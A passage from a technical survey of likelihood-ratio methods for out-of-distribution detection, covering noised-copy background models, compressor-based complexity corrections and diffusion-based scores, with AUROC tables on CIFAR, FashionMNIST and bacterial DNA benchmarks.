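A practical version of the idea computes likelihoods on the internal features of a trained image network instead of on pixels. Järve and colleagues took features from ResNet-18 classifiers, fitted a diffusion model to them and tested it on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark with near and far outliers. In the table, the diagonal Gaussian is a normal distribution fitted to the same features, assuming no correlations between them. The last column gives the best result among six established detectors that use the same classifiers.

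| Training data | Outliers | Diffusion likelihood | Diagonal Gaussian | Best established detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.933, compared with 0.1 or less for likelihoods on pixels. The result for ImageNet-200 was much worse. The simple Gaussian beat the diffusion model there, which suggests that the diffusion model fitted these features badly. Järve and colleagues suspect that it lacked the capacity for the dataset's 200 classes.

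*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to the larger ImageNet-1K collection. It fitted a diffusion model to the features of each of three networks (MAE, DINO and DINOv2) trained on images without labels. Averaged over four sets of outliers, the AUROC was 0.638 with MAE, 0.872 with DINO and 0.932 with DINOv2. A nearest-neighbour detector, which flags inputs whose features lie far from those of the training images, scored 0.666, 0.873 and 0.931 on the same features. Similar scores are to be expected, because distance to the nearest training examples is a rough estimate of density, so the detector makes much the same assumption that outliers are spread uniformly.

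The choice of features made far more difference than the choice of density estimate. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, likelihood scored 0.993 with DINOv2 features and 0.414 with MAE features, so the reversal seen with pixels can also occur in a feature space. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. A detector that thresholds likelihood on its features uses no outliers to fit the density, but those features already reflect a great deal of data from outside the detector's training set.

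## A model trained on noised copies of the training data

Likelihood can mislead because much of an input is easy to predict whatever the input contains. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that part's contribution to the score in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a second model on randomly corrupted copies of the training data and subtracted its log-likelihood from the first model's.

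Ren and colleagues came to the problem through bacterial DNA. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments could help doctors diagnose infections such as sepsis. But they cite estimates that 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown, and a classifier will assign these to known classes. When they trained an autoregressive model on ten known groups of bacteria, its likelihood distinguished those groups from newly discovered ones with an AUROC of only 0.626.

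The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and related bacteria tend to have similar values. An unfamiliar sequence could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it contained no pattern typical of the known groups. Black pixels had the same effect in FashionMNIST, where the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.85. The most probable images were mostly sandals, which leave much of the frame empty.

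### How the background cancels

Ren and colleagues assume that each position in an input belongs to one of two components. The background component, x_B, follows the general statistics of the population, and the semantic component, x_S, contains the patterns specific to the in-distribution data. In a text, for example, common words such as "the" would be background and the rarer, more informative words would be semantic. Nobody observes which positions belong to which component. If the two are independent, then

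p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S)

Write p_θ for the model of the training data and p_θ0 for the background model. The likelihood-ratio score splits into two parts:

S(x) = [log p_θ(x_B) − log p_θ0(x_B)] + [log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ0(x_S)]

Ren and colleagues then make two assumptions. The first is that both models capture the background equally well, so the first bracket is close to zero. The second is that p_θ concentrates more sharply on the semantic patterns than p_θ0 does, so the second bracket is large when an input contains them. In an autoregressive model, what remains is a sum over the semantic positions:

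S(x) ≈ Σ log [p_θ(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1}) / p_θ0(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1})]

The cancellation doesn't require the components to be independent, which is doubtful for photographs, since ships usually appear on water. For a fixed split, the chain rule gives p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S | x_B). If the two models agree on p(x_B), the background term cancels, and the score compares how well each model predicts the object given its background.

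A bigger difficulty is splitting an image into background and semantic positions, because the position of the background also carries information about the object. In a picture of a shirt, the black background pixels trace the shirt's outline. The proxy framework avoids this problem because it doesn't require labeling positions as background or semantic.

### Training on noise

The method has four steps:

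1. Train a model on the in-distribution data.
2. Copy the training data and, at each position independently, replace the letter or pixel value with a random one with probability μ.
3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the copies. Optionally, add L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ, to discourage the model from memorising its data.
4. Subtract the second log-likelihood from the first and flag inputs with low scores.

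A small example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose an input is a pair of letters, where G and C each have frequency 0.4 and A and T each have frequency 0.1. Half the time the second letter copies the first, and otherwise it is drawn independently with the same frequencies. The copying is the structure and the letter frequencies are the background, so an ideal background model would keep the frequencies and treat the letters as independent. The last column instead uses the exact distribution of noised copies, with μ = 0.2 and replacements drawn evenly from all four letters.

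| Pair | Likelihood | Ratio to ideal background | Ratio to noised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 0.280 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| AA | 0.055 | 5.50 | 1.20 |
| GC | 0.080 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| AT | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Likelihood ranks GC above AA because G and C are common, although only AA shows the copying pattern. Both ratios rank AA above GC. But noising does not completely remove the effect of the background. Neither GC nor AT shows the pattern, yet GC scores much higher in the ratio that uses the model trained on noised copies.

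The same happens in images. If the first model gives black a probability of 1 at some pixel, a model that exactly fits copies noised at μ = 0.3 gives it only about 0.7. The pixel then adds 0.36 to the score, in natural logarithms, when it should add nothing. In practice, the object's pixels dominate the score in Ren and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel maps.

The method's implied proxy is a distribution of inputs that share the training data's background statistics but lack its structure. The noise rate μ determines how much structure is missing. At μ = 0, the proxy is the training distribution and every score is zero. At μ = 1, with replacements drawn uniformly from all values, the proxy is uniform and the score is the plain likelihood, apart from a constant. The designer has to find a useful rate between these extremes.

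The proxy also contains some intact training data, which caps the score as in the mixtures discussed earlier. The probability that none of an input's D positions is replaced is (1 − μ)^D, so with exact densities no score can exceed −D log(1 − μ). For a DNA sequence of 250 letters at μ = 0.1, the cap is about 26.

### Results on images and DNA

Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for images and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one letter at a time, for DNA. The table compares the AUROC of their method with those of plain likelihood and three classifier-based detectors. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest training class. The ensemble averages the predictions of 20 separately trained classifiers. The binary classifier learns to distinguish training data from noised copies of it.

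| Method | FashionMNIST, MNIST outliers | CIFAR-10, SVHN outliers | Known bacteria, new bacteria as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| Ratio, noise only | 0.973 | 0.931 | 0.732 |
| Ratio, noise and L2 | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |
| Binary classifier | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.635 |

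The ratio corrects likelihood's failure on both image tasks. It gives the best results in the table for FashionMNIST and DNA, while the ensemble does slightly better on CIFAR-10. Unlike the ratio, the ensemble needs class labels for its training data.

The in-distribution images with the lowest scores, which the detector would flag first, include striped dresses and sandals with high straps. The highest scores go to typical shirts and bags. The detector therefore tends to treat rare kinds of clothing as outliers.

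Background pixels still affect likelihood in newer models. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) used a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of images and their predicted labels. Selecting the CIFAR-10 images more strictly improved their separation from SVHN, but the paper concludes that further improvement requires reducing the influence of background pixels, as Ren and colleagues proposed. That conclusion supports Ren and colleagues' diagnosis but does not test their noised background model.

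### Bacteria discovered after the training data

Ren and colleagues wanted a test closer to practical use than a pair of unrelated image datasets, so they built one from 11,672 bacterial genomes, split by the year each genus (the taxonomic level just above species) was discovered. The ten in-distribution genera were known before 2011. The outliers are sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016, used for tuning, and sixty discovered after 2016, used for the final test. The in-distribution test sequences also come from genomes released after 2016, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising newer data. Each input is a fragment of 250 letters, a length that sequencing machines commonly produce.

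Contrasting the two models made the score roughly independent of GC-content. Even so, the detector's AUROC was 0.755, which means it misranks about a quarter of the pairs made up of one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution input.

The likelihood ratio tended to perform better on outlier genera that were less closely related to the training genera. Its AUROC had a correlation of 0.57 with genetic distance, compared with 0.28 for the ensemble. The ratio's AUROC was 0.904 for *Moorea*, a distant genus, but only 0.535 and 0.514 for the two closest genera, *Lelliottia* and *Leclercia*. The ensemble scored 0.866 and 0.807 on those two, so their fragments contain evidence that the ratio misses.

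This pattern fits poorly with a literal reading of the proxy. Ren and colleagues took the idea of random replacement from genetic mutation, and close relatives differ from the training genera by relatively few mutations. But natural selection, unlike random replacement, removes many mutations that damage working genes. So a close relative can keep much of the structure that the background model is supposed to lack, which probably explains its high score.

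Later classifier-based detectors have used the same benchmark. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) used it to test a classifier designed to account for an input's distance from the training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reached an AUROC of 0.77 with a transformer pretrained on unlabelled data, and 0.86 when they added ten labelled examples from each outlier class. They give the previous best as 0.66, but the likelihood ratio scored 0.755, so pretraining alone improved on it by only about 0.015.

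### Choosing the noise rate

Ren and colleagues chose μ and λ by measuring AUROC on outliers different from those in the final test. They used NotMNIST letters for the FashionMNIST model, greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model, and the 2011–2016 genera for DNA. The designer still needs some outliers for this tuning and has to hope that they resemble those the system will meet.

When Ren and colleagues tuned μ and λ for FashionMNIST, six of the nine combinations they tried did worse than chance at detecting NotMNIST, another set of characters, with AUROCs from 0.358 to 0.489. The best combination reached 0.798. The detector behind the headline result of 0.994 on MNIST therefore does considerably less well on NotMNIST.

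When no outliers are available for tuning, Ren and colleagues suggest simulating them by replacing 2% of the pixels in in-distribution images. Tuning this way selected μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. They describe the performance as reasonable and the settings as easy to tune. But in their table, the same settings gave an AUROC of only 0.414 on NotMNIST, so the simulation selected a detector that works on digits but not on letters.

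Tuning was more reliable for DNA. Tuning on simulated outliers with 10% of their letters replaced gave the same parameters as tuning on real outlier bacteria, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. Ren and colleagues chose 10% because bacteria of the same family are about 90% similar on average, so they had independent knowledge of how outliers differ from the training data.

The designer must also choose a threshold. Seldon's *Likelihood Ratios for Outlier Detection*, the documentation for an open-source version of the method, warns that a good threshold is often hard to find. The software can infer one from a batch containing both normal data and outliers, but only if the user knows roughly what share of the batch is normal.

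### Why a classifier fails on the same task

The binary classifier's AUROC of 0.455 on FashionMNIST is surprising because Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that an ideal classifier between two distributions ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio of the distributions' densities. The classifier and the two generative models estimate roughly the same ratio, although Ren and colleagues tuned the classifier's noise rate separately and never set it above 0.1.

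With exact densities, both methods should succeed. Noising gives every possible image some probability, while a perfect model of clothing would give handwritten digits almost none, so the ratio would flag practically every digit.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the classifier learns features that help it detect noise but not other outliers. A network can distinguish clean clothing images from noised ones by stray pixels alone. Images of digits have no stray pixels, so such a network has no basis for flagging them. In their view, a generative model captures more fundamental features of how the data arise.

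The contrast also means that the proxy alone cannot explain the ratio's success. Neither generative model saw a digit during training, so the score depends on how the two networks extrapolate to digits. Even input scaling affects this extrapolation. When Ren and colleagues rescaled pixel values to between −1 and 1 and trained the networks longer, the AUROC on MNIST fell to 0.936.

### Other models and other kinds of noise

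Two groups tested the method with different generative models and obtained much worse results on CIFAR-10. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) used VAEs. With FashionMNIST as the training data, the ratio still detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.924. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.265, only slightly better than the 0.193 of plain likelihood. Xiao and colleagues point out that the ratio relies on differences in how well the two models predict each pixel. A VAE compresses the whole image into a few hidden variables, which smooths out the background and reduces those differences.

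In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) obtained 0.844 on the FashionMNIST task with a VAE and 0.850 with Glow. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they obtained 0.050 with the VAE and 0.479 with Glow. Glow computes exact likelihoods, so the VAE's approximation can't be the only cause of the low scores on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 also scored 0.002 on MNIST, even though they had tuned the background model's settings to score as high as possible on that dataset.

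They then changed the corruption used to train the background model. The next table gives AUROC values for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The corruptions include random pixels, Gaussian blur, and a blur that splits each colour channel into 32 component patterns and keeps only the strongest.

| Corruption | SVHN | MNIST | CelebA | Random static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, μ = 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.825 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
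| Gaussian blur | 0.947 | 0.117 | 0.458 | 0.839 |
| Keep 4 of 32 patterns | 0.913 | 0.731 | 0.324 | 0.906 |
| Keep 10 of 32 patterns | 0.564 | 0.984 | 0.343 | 0.225 |

Some of these results fit the implied proxies. A model of blurred photographs is a plausible proxy for smooth house numbers but a poor one for sharp handwritten strokes, and random pixels are a good proxy for static. No corruption in the table does better than chance on CelebA.

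Brightness had an even stronger effect. When the same CelebA portraits went from one-fifth of normal brightness to 1.8 times normal, the score of the detector trained with random pixels rose from 0.010 to 0.870, and the score of the one trained with Gaussian blur fell from 0.941 to 0.004. Both corruptions leave an image's overall brightness largely unchanged, so the background models could learn little about how outliers might differ in brightness.

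Choi and colleagues found similar instability in random network distillation, a detector that trains a network to respond differently to clean and corrupted images. When they trained it with Gaussian blur, its AUROC on CelebA rose from 0.053 to 0.917 over the same brightness range. They conclude that methods trained on synthetic outliers work only in certain situations. Their score, ROSE, measures how strongly an input would change the trained model's parameters and needs no synthetic outliers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.774 to 0.976 in this test.

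### Background models for DNA without noise

Bai, Ren and Sun, in *MLR-OOD*, object that tuning on one set of outliers is unrealistic for DNA, since an unknown sequence may come from a virus, a human cell or another bacterium. Their method removes the noise rate altogether. It trains a separate LSTM on each known class and uses the highest of the resulting likelihoods. For the background, it fits a Markov chain, which predicts each letter from the few letters before it, to the very sequence under test:

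S(x) = max_k log p_k(x) − log p_Markov(x)

The simplest Markov chain uses only letter frequencies, and it shows how the second term corrects for GC-content. For a sequence of 250 letters in which G and C are equally common, as are A and T, the chain's log-likelihood is −347 if GC-content is 50% and −326 if it is 70%. Subtracting this log-likelihood removes the advantage of 21 that the sequence with 70% GC-content gets from its composition alone. The implied outliers are sequences that have simple short-range statistics but lack the longer patterns typical of a known class.

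MLR-OOD did better than the noised-copy ratio on bacteria at every fragment length tested, and its AUROC exceeded 0.9 for sequences of at least 1,000 letters. Most of the gain came from modelling each class separately, and the Markov chain added less. The Markov correction slightly reduced accuracy on viruses because the highest class likelihood was already insensitive to GC-content. The noised-copy ratio remained somewhat biased by GC-content on viruses and on plasmids, which are small DNA molecules separate from a cell's main genome.

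Recent work has also treated the need for tuning as a drawback. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, presents the ratio as an improvement on likelihood but notes that the user must still discover the background statistics and train a model of them. *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding* tested three scores derived from a classifier that identifies insects from short DNA sequences. It excluded methods that need complex tuning and methods that need sample outliers during training, a requirement it considered infeasible in real use.

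## A lossless compressor as the model of outliers

A file compressor can also serve as the background model, and it needs no training or noise-rate tuning. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compares an image's likelihood under a trained model with its compressed file size in a format such as PNG or FLIF. These formats are lossless, so the image can be recovered exactly from the file. The comparison is a likelihood ratio because every lossless compressor implicitly assigns a probability to every input.

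### From file size to probability

A code gives each possible input its own string of bits, called a codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder can detect where each one ends. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the example of a code that maps a to 0, b to 10 and c to 11.

Now suppose someone feeds random bits to the decoder. It outputs a whenever the first bit is 0, which happens half the time, and it outputs b and c a quarter of the time each. In general, a codeword of L(x) bits comes up with probability 2^(−L(x)). No sequence of bits can begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities cannot add up to more than one:

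Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. If the sum, Z, is less than one, some bit strings decode to nothing, and dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

p_proxy(x) = 2^(−L(x)) / Z

Feeding random bits to the decoder also draws samples from this distribution, as *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) explains.

Conversely, any distribution p has a prefix code with lengths −log2 p(x), rounded up to whole bits. A model's negative log-likelihood is therefore the size of the file that an ideal compressor using that model would produce, and both can be measured in bits.

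Storing an image without compression is also a code. It gives every CIFAR-10 image the same length, 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, and therefore the same probability. This is the uniform proxy again, so plain likelihood is the special case in which the images are left uncompressed.

### The score and the outliers it assumes

Putting the compressor's distribution into the likelihood ratio, with logarithms to base 2 and without the constant log2 Z, gives

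S(x) = log2 p_in(x) + L(x)

The score is the number of bits the trained model would save over the compressor, and the detector flags inputs with small savings. Serrà and colleagues use the opposite sign and divide both terms by the number of values in the image. All their images have the same size, so the division doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose a model trained on CIFAR-10 needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph of a ship and 2.0 for a house number. Likelihood alone then ranks the house number as more in-distribution. If a lossless compressor needs 5.0 bits for the ship and 3.0 for the house number, the model saves 1.5 bits on the ship and 1.0 on the house number, so the detector correctly flags the house number first. If the compressor instead needed 3.7 bits for the house number, the saving there would be 1.7 and the detector would wrongly flag the ship first.

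This method assumes that outliers are inputs that a general-purpose compressor encodes well relative to the trained model. Serrà and colleagues think of the compressor as a universal model, suited to all inputs and not biased towards any particular content. The trained model should encode data like its training data better than the compressor does, and lose that advantage on other data.

PNG can serve as the proxy without producing images that look like the outliers. It predicts each value from its neighbours and then shortens repeated sequences, so a random valid PNG file would probably show a jumble of streaks, repeats and static, and hardly ever a house number. The method only needs PNG's compression to fall short of the trained model's by less on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs.

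Serrà and colleagues suggest several ways to set a threshold. One is to flag an input when its score is below zero, which means that the compressor needs fewer bits than the model. However, a network trained on photographs may predict unfamiliar photographs better than PNG does, which would make their scores positive too. Another way is to use a quantile of the training data's scores. They report only AUROC, so they don't test any of these thresholds.

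### How closely likelihood follows complexity

The correction is based on evidence that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored twelve datasets. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihoods, followed by three greyscale collections with large black backgrounds. Random static got the lowest, below traffic signs and TinyImageNet, which contains photographs in 200 classes. With PixelCNN++, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.25 bits per dimension for single colours, 1.19 for SVHN, 2.21 for CIFAR-10 test images and 8.22 for static.

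These datasets differ in many ways, so Serrà and colleagues also varied complexity directly. They divided images of static into square blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and replaced each block with its average colour. The largest block covers the whole image and leaves a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, although none of the images looked like a CIFAR-10 photograph.

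They conclude that complexity plays a major role, since only the block size differed. But averaging also reduces contrast. The values in uniform static have a standard deviation of 74, and the average of 1,024 such values has a standard deviation of only 2.3, so the final images are all close to mid-grey. The experiment cannot separate the effects of complexity and contrast.

A later experiment comes closer to separating the effects of variance and complexity. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ran much the same test as Kim and Yoon, adding faint noise to SVHN images and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, but they also measured the variance of the pixel values. The noise raised the variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet it pushed the likelihoods of the SVHN images below those of CIFAR-10. Low variance therefore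 cannot explain why SVHN images normally score so high. Low complexity is a better candidate, because even faint noise makes smooth areas much harder to compress.

Serrà and colleagues also measured the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across all their datasets. It ranged from −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and from −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Compressed size alone detects house numbers about as poorly as Glow's likelihood does, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083. On traffic signs, compressed size has an AUROC of 0.356 and the likelihood 0.609, so the likelihood contains some information that compressed size lacks.

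Extreme datasets such as static and single colours can inflate a correlation, but Lu and colleagues found the same pattern within the CIFAR-10 test set alone. The rank correlation between a model's density and an image's simplicity, measured by JPEG size, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model. They then retrained models on only the tenth of the training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. Glow's new ranking of the test images had a correlation of 1.00 with its original ranking, and still 0.84 to 0.89 when it was trained on a single complex image. For PixelCNN++, the correlation in the single-image test was only 0.13. Glow, at least, therefore assigns higher density to simple images even when it isn't trained on them.

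The bias also appears in brain recordings. The flow that Bomatter and Gouk trained on electroencephalograms gave its highest likelihoods to completely flat segments.

### Results with three compressors

The table gives Serrà and colleagues' AUROC values for models trained on CIFAR-10, with and without the FLIF correction. The last row shows whether the detector wrongly treats new CIFAR-10 images as outliers, so its ideal value is 0.5.

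| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

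The correction helps most with SVHN, whose images are much simpler than CIFAR-10's. It also helps with traffic signs, which tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs but have lower likelihoods. Neither property alone reliably identifies traffic signs as outliers, but a low likelihood in an image that compresses so well suggests that it is an outlier.

The correction helps least with near outliers. CIFAR-100 images are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, so it has little bias to remove, and with PixelCNN++ the AUROC rises only from 0.526 to 0.535. On TinyImageNet, the correction makes PixelCNN++ worse. Serrà and colleagues point out that both datasets share some classes with CIFAR-10, including certain animals and vehicles, so their images are not all true outliers.

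They describe the score as free of parameters, but the designer still has to choose a compressor, and each compressor is a different proxy. These are their results for Glow with three of them:

| Training data | Outliers | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
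| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

On MNIST, switching between FLIF and JPEG2000 changes detection from near-perfect to chance level. Serrà and colleagues treat such cases as isolated and suggest that better compressors will give better detectors. But although FLIF almost always produced the smallest files in their experiments, detection of SVHN and TinyImageNet was better with JPEG2000. So a compressor that fits images well in general is not necessarily the best model of a particular set of outliers.

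They also suggest that larger generative models help. In a comparison labelled as using PNG, Glow's AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.783 to 0.950 when the number of flow steps per block doubled from 16 to 32. But the table above gives the larger model 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. Almost all of the improvement therefore seems to come from the compressor, not the larger model.

### The dispute over training images

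Serrà and colleagues computed their in-distribution scores on the same images they used to train the model. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, object that this means the results can't be compared with their own. A model can fit its training images better than new images from the same source, which makes every new image look slightly like an outlier.

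The last row of the first table shows the size of this effect. With Glow and FLIF, the corrected score separates CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-10 training images with an AUROC of 0.618. The same detector scores 0.736 on CIFAR-100, so its margin over chance is only twice as large for outliers as for new in-distribution images. The effect is small for PixelCNN++, where the AUROC between test and training images is 0.514.

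A deployed detector would have the same problem if its designer set the threshold at a quantile of the training scores. New in-distribution images would tend to score lower than the training images, so the detector would raise more false alarms than intended. The designer can avoid this by setting the threshold on held-out images instead.

Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the test on held-out images, using PNG. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they obtained an AUROC of 0.754 with Glow and 0.823 with PixelCNN++, far below the 0.950 and 0.929 that Serrà and colleagues reported with FLIF. Most of that gap probably comes from the compressor, because Serrà and colleagues' PNG results, which do use training images, are 0.787 for both models. That is only 0.033 above Schirrmeister and colleagues' result for Glow and below their result for PixelCNN++. The networks also differ, because Schirrmeister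 and colleagues started from models pretrained on a large general image collection.

A third test, in *The Signal in the Noise*, also used PNG and held-out images and gave 0.782 with a continuous flow. The correction repairs the failure on SVHN, but with PNG the result is closer to 0.8 than to 0.95.

### Where the correction does harm

Serrà and colleagues reported results only for models trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. With other training data, the PNG correction can make detection much worse. The next table shows AUROC with and without the correction, all measured on held-out images.

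| Training data | Outliers | Model | Likelihood | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Glow (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 0.983 | 0.744 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Continuous flow (*The Signal in the Noise*) | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Glow (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 0.492 | 0.441 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Continuous flow (*The Signal in the Noise*) | 0.728 | 0.224 |
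| CelebA | SVHN | Continuous flow (*The Signal in the Noise*) | 0.179 | 0.077 |

When the training data are house numbers, likelihood alone detects CIFAR-10 photographs because they are more complex than the house numbers. The correction raises the score of images with large compressed files, which removes much of that advantage.

A little algebra shows when complexity cancels. Suppose the trained model's cost for an image consists of a constant a, a part proportional to the compressed size, and a remainder r(x):

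−log2 p_in(x) = a + cL(x) + r(x)

The remainder measures how much harder the image is for the model than its complexity would predict, which is what the detector should respond to. Substituting this into the score gives

S(x) = (1 − c)L(x) − a − r(x)

Complexity drops out of the score only if c = 1, meaning that each extra bit in the compressed file adds exactly one bit to the model's code length. If c is below 1, the score still rises with complexity, and the detector tends to flag simple images whatever it was trained on. This would explain both the gain on SVHN outliers and the loss on CIFAR-10 outliers. It would not explain the last row of the table, where the correction made house numbers harder to detect even though they generally compress better than portraits.

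Schirrmeister and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two models. Networks such as Glow learn features common to all natural images, such as smooth patches, but PNG encodes those features differently. Their contributions to the two likelihoods therefore don't fully cancel in the ratio, and the score partly measures the difference between the network and PNG. To reduce this mismatch, they replace PNG with a second network of the same design, trained on general images.

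A designer could also estimate the strength of the correction. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found the same complexity bias in rectified flow, a relative of diffusion models, while looking for images that a model had memorised. It divides its test statistic by the compressed size raised to a power β, where β is the slope of a straight line relating the two quantities on logarithmic scales. A fitted correction might suit OOD detection better than a fixed one, although it would add a parameter.

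Lu and colleagues argue that corrections of this kind can improve detection while leaving the preference for simple images largely intact. As evidence, they report that a combination of Glow's density and JPEG complexity still has a rank correlation of 0.96 with JPEG complexity. But they define JPEG complexity as the negative of the compressed size, so simpler images have higher values. Adding it to Glow's log-density would strengthen the preference for simple images. If they combined the two this way, the result has little bearing on Serrà and colleagues' score, which adds the compressed size.

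A suitable compressor may also be unavailable for less common kinds of data, as *The Signal in the Noise* notes. Its noise-based test, SITN, needs no compressor and did better than the PNG-corrected score on all six pairs of datasets in the paper's experiments.

### Diffusion models without an outside compressor

Likelihood fails for diffusion models in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports that likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Measuring how sharply an image's path towards pure noise bends gives 0.965 on the same pair, with a model trained on ImageNet.

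*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) keeps the likelihood and takes the complexity correction from the diffusion model itself. The model learns to predict the noise in an image at T noise levels, and its ELBO combines the prediction errors from all of them. At the lowest levels, the faint noise is easier to predict in a simple image, even an unfamiliar one. At higher levels, the noise hides fine detail, so the prediction depends more on the image's overall structure.

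Write E_low for the average error at noise levels below a chosen level k, and E_all for the average over all levels. The score is

S(x) = E_low(x) − E_all(x)

E_all takes the place of the model's negative log-likelihood, and E_low takes the place of the compressed size. Since E_all is itself a weighted average of E_low and the average error at the remaining levels, E_high, the score can also be written as

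S(x) = (1 − k/T) [E_low(x) − E_high(x)]

The detector therefore flags images whose error at high noise is large compared with their error at low noise. The implied outliers have detail that the model predicts easily but overall structure that it does not. This interpretation is less exact than the one for PNG because Goodier and Campbell use absolute instead of squared errors and give more weight to high noise levels, so the two averages are no longer strict bounds on log-likelihoods.

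Goodier and Campbell tested the score on 1,000 held-out images from each dataset. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, AUROC rose from 0.784 without the correction to 0.985 with k at half of T, and to 1.000 with k at a third of T or less. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.941 to between 0.947 and 0.964, depending on k. They highlight the best value of k for each pair, but every value they tried improved on the uncorrected score.

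The uncorrected AUROC of 0.941 is hard to reconcile with Heng and colleagues' 0.091 for the same pair. The change in the loss might explain some of the difference, but Goodier and Campbell's own plots show a higher average error on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN at every noise level, which would normally put the AUROC below 0.5. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.941 into 0.059, close to Heng and colleagues' result. The improvement on FashionMNIST is therefore stronger evidence that the correction works.

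## A deliberately limited version of the same model

Goodier and Campbell's score uses part of the diffusion model's own loss in place of an outside compressor. Three other criteria also derive both terms of the ratio from the training data alone. One compares an image model with a copy restricted to nearby pixels, and the other two compare different likelihood estimates from a single VAE.

### A copy that sees only nearby pixels

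Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, train a full autoregressive model and a second, local one on the same images. The local model may use only earlier pixels that lie within h rows and h columns of the one it is predicting:

p_local(x) = Π p(x_ij | earlier pixels within distance h)

With h = 3, each prediction uses 24 pixels, three to the left and 21 in the three rows above. The network's first layer takes these pixels as input, and every later layer works on one position at a time, so the neighbourhood never widens. In the full model, later layers also combine neighbouring positions, and each one widens the neighbourhood.

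The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

S(x) = log p_full(x) − log p_local(x)

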